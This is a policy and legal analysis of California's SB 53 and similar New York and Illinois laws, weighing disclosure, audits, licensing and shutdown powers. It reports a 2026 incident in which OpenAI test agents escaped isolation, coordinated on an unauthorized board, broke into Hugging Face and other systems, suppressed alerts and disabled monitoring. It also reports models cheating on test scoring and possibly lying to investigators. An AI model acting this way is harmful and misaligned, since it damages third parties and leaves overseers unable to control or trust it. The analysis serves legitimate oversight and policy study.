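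This allegation is much easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because a reader only has to search three documents for a tier. But the absence of a tier from a card does not prove that OpenAI never assigned one, since a company can promise to assess a risk without promising to publish the result. SB 53 closes much of this gap by requiring large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in each transparency report. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the new framework, a summary should have appeared. If OpenAI did not assess Astra for this risk, it seems to have broken the framework. The complaint about manipulation is weaker, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation.

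Forlini could not establish why OpenAI had left out the tiers. OpenAI could easily print four numbers in a system card, but each number would commit the company to particular mitigations and give critics a fixed standard to hold it to. OpenAI, whose valuation Gallagher puts at $730 billion, would face at most $3 million in fines for three violations.

Gallagher's account of a Google release shows that a critic can sometimes get more information by asking. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project, a watchdog, asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that those for the older model still applied. When the group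 asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further tests and that they confirmed the update was safe, but provided no results that anybody could examine.

### A promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause if a model reached a stated level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was so prominent that nobody needed a watchdog to find it, and people argued instead about the company's reasons. However, Zhu's count shows that Anthropic did not clearly announce many of the smaller changes in the same rewrite.

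Gallagher quotes two of them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments, but he considered it real.

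His argument deserves some weight, since Los Angeles restaurant inspectors also seem to have become lenient near a threshold. An AI company's testers may report a dangerous capability more frankly if the report does not automatically stop the release. But the company then has to do less in response to a frank report. Anthropic could also have tried to reduce the pressure by letting outsiders judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, though it would have had to accept a verdict it couldn't control.

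Kaplan's reason resembles Anthropic's argument for SB 53, that competing developers needed a common legal duty. But the law did not require any of Anthropic's competitors to promise a pause, so the company's pledge remained as much of a competitive disadvantage as before.

Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that held back returns. Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important of those she describes, because current laws can do nothing about it.

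Gallagher's main legal point concerns the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. On her reading, the pledge to pause was always in a voluntary document, so Anthropic could withdraw it without breaking the law. An observer who had read about both SB 53 and the pledge could easily have assumed that the state would enforce the pledge.

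Anthropic has not restored the pledge. In September 2026, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). This would partly answer Kaplan's objection, because a company that slowed down under such an agreement would not be doing so alone. The legislators did not see the agreement as a replacement for laws, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

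### Agents that escaped from their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Agents running on the models escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and the Associated Press.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
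|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |

The victim therefore disclosed the attack before the developer did. The California Department of Justice's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days afterwards. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out.

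OpenAI told the public within about a day of identifying its agents, which would have met both California's and New York's deadlines for incident reports. But California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests that, according to Anadolu Agency, dated back to April.

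On the prevailing account, SB 53 did not require a report about the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The statute defines three kinds of incident that require actual harm. The attack does not fit any of them, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion.

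The remaining kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, is harder to dismiss. The state alleges that OpenAI's models have tried to deceive the systems monitoring them, although a model can get out of a test environment without deceiving anyone. The Associated Press also reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Such an incident might be reportable if it also demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI has filed one.

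Other American laws would not have filled the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general duty to disclose dangerous behavior that a company discovers in testing. Public companies must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules protect investors and people whose data leaked, but they do not help anyone who wants to know whether a developer can control its models.

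Outsiders compared the attack with OpenAI's published promises within days of the announcement. The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several experts who thought the attack met the definition of Critical. Johnston agreed but pointed out a possible loophole. Part of the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws the agents used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly but promised a review and a technical report.

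The February dispute also came back. OpenAI had argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, which gave critics a more precise test to apply to newer models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days, so on OpenAI's own interpretation the newer models seemed to need those safeguards, and Johnston asked where they were. The agents' behavior does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

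It is unclear whether California could enforce the promise to halt. In February, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding under SB 53. In July, after OpenAI had published its separate governance framework, she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has both a detailed policy and a separate document written for regulators, and a critic who catches it breaking the detailed policy may have no legal case.

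The outside reports of August 26 added facts that readers could not have found in a system card. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said that its AI was looking for secret information to cheat on the test, and press reports described a theft of the answers. METR concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. A developer that believed the earlier account might only secure the answers, which would do little to stop agents from investigating the scoring.

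Redwood Research, whose proposal for risk reports called for this kind of unfavorable evidence, published its report on the same day. Outside scrutiny of this depth, including both organizations' investigations, came only after another company had been harmed. Before the attack, outsiders had no comparable record of how the agents communicated. METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

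Another incident involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The state's complaint appears to refer to it, without naming it, when it lists "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" among the systems that OpenAI's agents attacked or entered without permission. According to the complaint's summary, OpenAI and third parties jointly identified these further attacks. The summary doesn't give dates for notifying the victims, so it can't be used to compare the delay with the one at Hugging Face. SB 53's definitions would probably exclude a breach of health records for the same reasons as the attack on Hugging Face.

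OpenAI continued to find incidents by reviewing its agents' past activity. In late September it disclosed that agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings.

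The attack led to more change than any other case. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and began rewriting its safety rules. It also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, including a model bypassing another organization's security and compromising confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to request changes to the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also regards the outcome as a mistake. Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for agents that escape control.

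The disclosure rules seem to deserve little credit for this. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems and announced it, and OpenAI then confirmed its role, though SB 53 did not require it to. The published framework mattered afterwards because critics could use it to ask why the company had not already stopped.

### What California's Attorney General has done

In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. By the end of September, however, Bonta had announced a formal investigation concerning Hugging Face and served OpenAI with a subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes this as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity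 incidents involving the company. At about the same time, Bonta said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same grounds. By early December, Bonta had announced no penalty under SB 53 and no action over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the missing risk tiers or Anthropic's rewrite. His office does not comment on investigations, so it may be pursuing some of these in private.

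The older laws have practical advantages for the state. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business practices whether or not they involve a catastrophic risk, and a nuisance claim can rest on the danger that OpenAI's tests pose to the public. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, and either remedy could hurt OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53.

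OpenAI's published assurances are central to the case. The state alleges that the company told customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, OpenAI will be penalized for breaking promises it published, as the theory of credible commitment requires. Other developers may respond by publishing vaguer assurances.

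The complaint also contains information that SB 53 does not require any developer to publish. It says that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the problem may be larger because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions. The office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI's safety staff are among the people most likely to have it, and SB 53's whistleblower protections may cover those who come forward.

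OpenAI rejects the state's account. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

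## Legal and institutional analysis: what disclosure leaves unchecked

OpenAI told California's Attorney General about more than 80 losses of control while his office was investigating the company. SB 53 creates no inspectorate that could have found them itself. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law has no ban on dangerous releases, no audit requirement and no dedicated regulator because California's politicians had already rejected these measures. Illinois has since adopted one of them, and California is reconsidering the others.

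### The tobacco precedent

Governor Newsom's working group recommended that companies publish what they know about their models' risks and that independent bodies check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "trust but verify". Its main evidence for the need for independent checks is the history of cigarettes.

Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm, but they stressed uncertainty in public and supported research organizations that would call for more studies. One executive explained, "Doubt is our product." The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only one line on each pack, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The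 companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Lawsuits revealed the full story. A 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Outside scientists had published much of the truth decades earlier, so a duty to publish would not have been enough. The tobacco companies could still have cast doubt on whatever came out. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent must validate an industry's claims. They say they do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

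The tobacco comparison is also imperfect because outside researchers need an AI developer's cooperation far more than cancer researchers needed Philip Morris's. Cancer researchers could count deaths among smokers without the company's help, but an AI catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to count, and outsiders often cannot run the model that might cause it.

SB 53 adopted the first half of the working group's advice and little of the second. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by thirteen writers on how to carry out SB 53 and similar laws. It describes the law as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify what they say. That description is generous, because although the Office of Emergency Services can read what developers send and the Attorney General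 can sue, nothing in SB 53 gives either of them a right to test a model or demand the records behind a summary. Ziosi and her co-writers accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so the second is partly a defense of the first. The second report also discloses its contributors' later jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. None of this discredits the report, but it suggests that few people know the subject well, and any system of independent audits will have to recruit from the same small group.

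### Audits in Illinois

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the annual audit is where Illinois goes significantly further than California and New York. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The lead auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, describes any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls.

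Those rules include a requirement that companies follow their own frameworks, so the audit would produce the evidence of adherence that SB 53 lacks. An auditor might discover, for example, that a company had promised 200 hours of testing and stopped after 40. But because the auditor checks compliance, a company that has promised very little can pass easily.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These rules prohibit the crudest forms of corruption, but they leave the conflict of interest that bond raters have. The audit recurs every year, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The audit provisions do not require a company to change auditors after a few years, and they do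 not let the state choose one.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Some of these rules are sensible, because thieves could target security details stored on an auditor's laptop. However, an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare several hundred pages of test records with a framework.

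The developer must publish the audit report, with its own redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The state seems to get the same redacted copy. The act requires developers to send that version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and it grants those offices further access only "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to hold one sometimes, but they did not say how the state would get it.

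### California's auditors and the price of an investigation

California has regulated AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them, through two laws Newsom signed in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether an AI developer's internal controls meet state law. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under review at the audited company within the past year. A second, voluntary tier consists of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks.

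The audits remain voluntary, but a company that has one gets some legal protection. If somebody sues over harm that its model caused, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This gives developers a reason to commission audits, but it also makes lenient auditors more attractive, because a company that mainly wants evidence to show a judge doesn't want the audit to find problems.

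METR's investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of what serious checking costs. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), it used about $400,000 worth of computing services, which OpenAI provided free, and took six days instead of the planned two. There were more than 70,000 messages, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

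Although the inquiry depended on OpenAI, it was still useful because it corrected the record on what the agents had been trying to do. But $400,000 is a small expense for OpenAI and a large one for a nonprofit, and the next company under investigation may be less willing to pay. A state could charge developers a fee and appoint the investigators itself, but it would then need officials who can judge the quality of investigators.

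The European Union has partly separated expertise from the developers' budgets. Its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026, can issue an alert about a dangerous model, which triggers the European Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. As The Next Web points out, this arrangement does not settle who pays for the computing. SB 53 contains a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that might have helped, but the plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

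Some evaluators want to work inside AI companies permanently. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Newsom asked a group of experts whether the most advanced developers should have to accept embedded evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter that month in favor of standards for independent evaluators. An embedded evaluator could watch a test while it ran, whereas an annual auditor sees only the records the company kept. The drawback is conflicts of interest, a problem Johnson raises about the whole profession. An evaluator who spends every day with a company's engineers relies on them for explanations and may hope to join them.

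### How little a framework may promise

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a more basic complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. Even perfect verification would show only that companies had kept their promises, and the law does not require those promises to be adequate. ARI argues that a large company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not think they matter. It also argues that companies have no duty under SB 53 to reduce a catastrophic risk they discover in a model already on the market.

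The California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page explaining why a company has no protocols would arguably not meet that definition, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for the company's failure to publish a compliant document. Dismissing the risks could also count as a misleading statement if the company's own researchers took them seriously.

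A company can avoid both problems with a little more effort. It could describe a real procedure that begins only when a model reaches a capability level far beyond anything the company expects to build. It could also say that it consults outside assessors when appropriate. The statute requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each of ten matters, and these statements would do that. ARI is therefore right that a nearly empty framework would satisfy the law, even if an entirely empty one might not.

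Whether SB 53 requires a developer to act on a known danger depends on what the developer has promised. Suppose a large developer's framework says that it will withdraw any model that can help a novice make a pathogen, and the developer discovers that its current model can. SB 53 requires it to act, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework doesn't cover models already in use, the statute requires no mitigation. The developer could also rewrite a framework that promises withdrawal.

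The public might not even hear that the company had discovered a dangerous capability. The statute imposes no general duty to update a transparency report when later tests turn out badly, and a dangerous capability is not by itself a critical safety incident. The company could not make false or misleading statements about the risk, but it could probably comply by saying nothing new.

ARI proposes a legal minimum as the remedy. It points to New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, which would have required developers to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final law follows California's more closely. For a federal law, ARI wants an agency that can turn the industry's best practices into binding standards and revise them without waiting for Congress.

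The usual defense of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows what the standards should require. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents the law as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. Ziosi et al. describe the underlying dilemma, which is that a government may entrench rules that do not work if it acts too early, but the harm may come first if it waits for better evidence. Requiring companies to show what they do is a way for the government to learn before it sets standards.

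This is a good argument for starting with disclosure but a weaker one for stopping there, as Bommasani and colleagues' own example shows. Researchers had warned about weak security on the early internet long before 1988, when a student's runaway program disabled or infected 5% to 10% of all connected machines in a day. Policymakers treated it as an isolated incident, and nobody was responsible for acting on the evidence. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, its insecure design was too widespread to replace.

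SB 53 has a similar weakness. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not have to say whether the evidence now supports a minimum standard for safeguards. The legislature can consider that question at any time, but nothing prompts it to.

Newsom moved towards minimum standards on November 18, 2026, when he released recommendations developed under a September executive order. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A year of disclosures and incidents had evidently persuaded the governor that California could be more specific. The state could still set the wrong requirements,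 and that risk grows as it specifies more of them.

### Models at work before their release

A disclosure duty that begins at release suits products that have no effect until they are sold. But AI developers increasingly use their own most capable models to write code, generate training data and test other models. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, and giving an outside evaluator access does not count.

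The trigger also affects when information comes out. If a developer discovers an alarming ability in February and releases the model in May, the public may wait three months for a report that the company could have written at once. The report is also due on the release date, so a company rushing to launch has to rush the report too.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that a system card can describe how internal models helped build the model it covers, but is likely to leave out work that belongs to no particular product, such as an AI system that runs research experiments all year. They prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

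Their full list of disclosures covers the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. It includes the share of computing power that goes to internal models, how long the models work without human direction, and which employees have access to them. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they consider cheap to answer and unlikely to give much away:

- What worrying behavior does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
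- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its systems for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

A model that can alter the training of its successors could introduce a flaw that outlasts it, so a fall in human review from 90% to 20% would be an important warning even if nothing had gone wrong yet. SB 53 does not require companies to report how much human review takes place. It requires only a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so what the state learns depends on what the company chose to assess.

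Publishing some of this information could help attackers or the model itself evade the company's monitoring, or alarm competitors into racing harder. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They also admit that a duty to report every significant change could lead companies to rush the reports or fill them in badly.

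A more serious objection is that a regulator who receives such a report cannot check it. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could expose them later. That seems optimistic when so few people outside the company could compare the record with the facts. Their own examples better support giving outsiders access. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. The companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily and could presumably end them.

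### What developers do not know themselves

Even an honest developer with an embedded evaluator and no commercial pressure could publish incorrect claims about what its model can do, because tests may not reveal the model's abilities. For example, METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Its June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated.

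Assuming a 40-hour working week, the low figure is about a day and a half of work and the high one is nearly seven weeks. The estimate is lower when a cheating attempt counts as a failure, on the reasoning that the model did not do the task. Counting the attempt as a success raises the estimate, and this could be defended because a model that can find a way around a test is capable in a sense that matters for safety. METR did not consider the figures robust.

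Suppose a developer's framework promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The same test results would put GPT-5.6 Sol far below or far above that threshold, depending on how cheating was scored. If the framework did not specify how to score it, an auditor would have to accept either result. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that chose the low figure and explained why would be unlikely to break the law. Requiring the developer to publish both figures, with the scoring rule behind each, would at least let readers see how much depended on the choice.

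A government also cannot solve the problem for long by picking better tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend two public tests for tracking how well models can automate AI research, but warn that both are hard to run reliably and that the best models may soon score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Bommasani and colleagues likewise wrote that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. More research would help, as would reports of what models do in ordinary use, where they should be less likely to act as if they were being tested. In the meantime, a statement that tests found no dangerous capability should count for less when the tests were short, easy to cheat on or written for weaker models.

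### Secrets and speech

Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold information, and American law protects several of them. Under SB 53, nobody approves a developer's redactions before publication, and the statute does not specify who may ask to read the unredacted text that the developer must keep.

Illinois offers a partial remedy. Its auditors see the unredacted documents and must check compliance with the section of the act that limits redaction, so they should notice when a developer has blacked out something merely embarrassing. The developer can redact the auditor's report too, but would have to justify doing so.

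SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A model that a developer adapts for the military could therefore be exempt from some of the duties that apply to a model for civilian use.

The First Amendment also limits the disclosures that governments can require, because it restricts their power to make companies speak as well as their power to silence them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that made online businesses report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this requirement was likely unconstitutional because it forced companies to give opinions about lawful content and, in the court's view, made them censors for the state.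 The court reached this conclusion even though the reports would have gone to the state in confidence.

SB 53 looks safer from legal challenge, since it concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and much of what it requires is a factual account of what a company did. But a risk assessment is partly an opinion, and a developer could use *NetChoice* to argue that California may not compel it. Courts generally give states more freedom to require plain facts about a product, so a duty to report the results of a named test would probably be easier to defend than a duty to discuss how dangerous a model is.

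xAI brought the trade-secret argument to court in its challenge to AB 2013, the California law on training data. It claimed that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued. That was not a final judgment, and AB 2013 is a mild test, because it asks only for a high-level summary. A law that made developers list every dataset would be more useful to the novelist who wants to know about her book, and it would also give xAI a stronger case.

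### Who can stop a dangerous model

If a developer in California accurately reported that it had lost control of a model, SB 53 would let the Office of Emergency Services pass the report on to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but not order the company to do anything. The Attorney General could seek a small fine if the company had failed to follow its own framework, but he has had to rely on older laws to ask a court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct.

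Licensing would let a public body decide whether a model can be released. The developer would have to show that its model was safe enough, whereas a critic now has to show that it isn't, and a developer that stayed silent or filed a vague report would get no license. Licensing would also delay every model, including the great majority that would have harmed nobody. Small companies may be less able than large ones to withstand the delay, a concern that Bommasani and colleagues raise about burdensome rules in general. A licensing office would also face the same uncertainty as METR. An official who has to decide on a model with a time horizon of somewhere between 11 and 270 hours might refuse too often, or approve whatever the developer's lawyers could defend.

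Liability applies after harm has occurred, so officials don't have to understand the technology in advance. The threat of a large judgment also gives a developer a reason to take care even where no rule applies. The tobacco settlement shows that the sums can be enormous and that lawsuits can force companies to reveal secrets, but it came more than forty years after the first strong evidence of harm. A company that causes a disaster may be unable to pay for the damage, and no payment can compensate the people who died. Liability can also discourage disclosure, because plaintiffs can use a frank risk report as evidence.

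Emergency powers address the case that the other two handle worst, a danger that appears suddenly in a model already running. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists the shutdown requirement in the vetoed SB 1047 among the stricter provisions that SB 53 left out. Newsom's November recommendations revive and extend this requirement. According to Random Lengths News, companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI without human input.

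A mistaken shutdown could do serious damage if hospitals and banks had come to depend on the model, so the state would need clear criteria and a court that could review an order within hours. The state would also need to learn of the danger in time, but deadlines for incident reports depend on what the developer knows, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If a developer had published the model's weights, a shutdown order could not reach the copies that other people had downloaded.

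The proposed cap shows how much such powers would still depend on disclosure. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes it as a limit on the computing power that a company may use for AI research done by AI systems. The state could not enforce that limit without knowing how companies divide their computing power. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report this information, but it is among the information developers have most reason to keep from their competitors.

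Wiblin supports the plan and would go further in places, but he stresses that none of it is law. The legislature returns on December 7, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin doubts that Congress will override California soon and thinks a court challenge is the greater threat.
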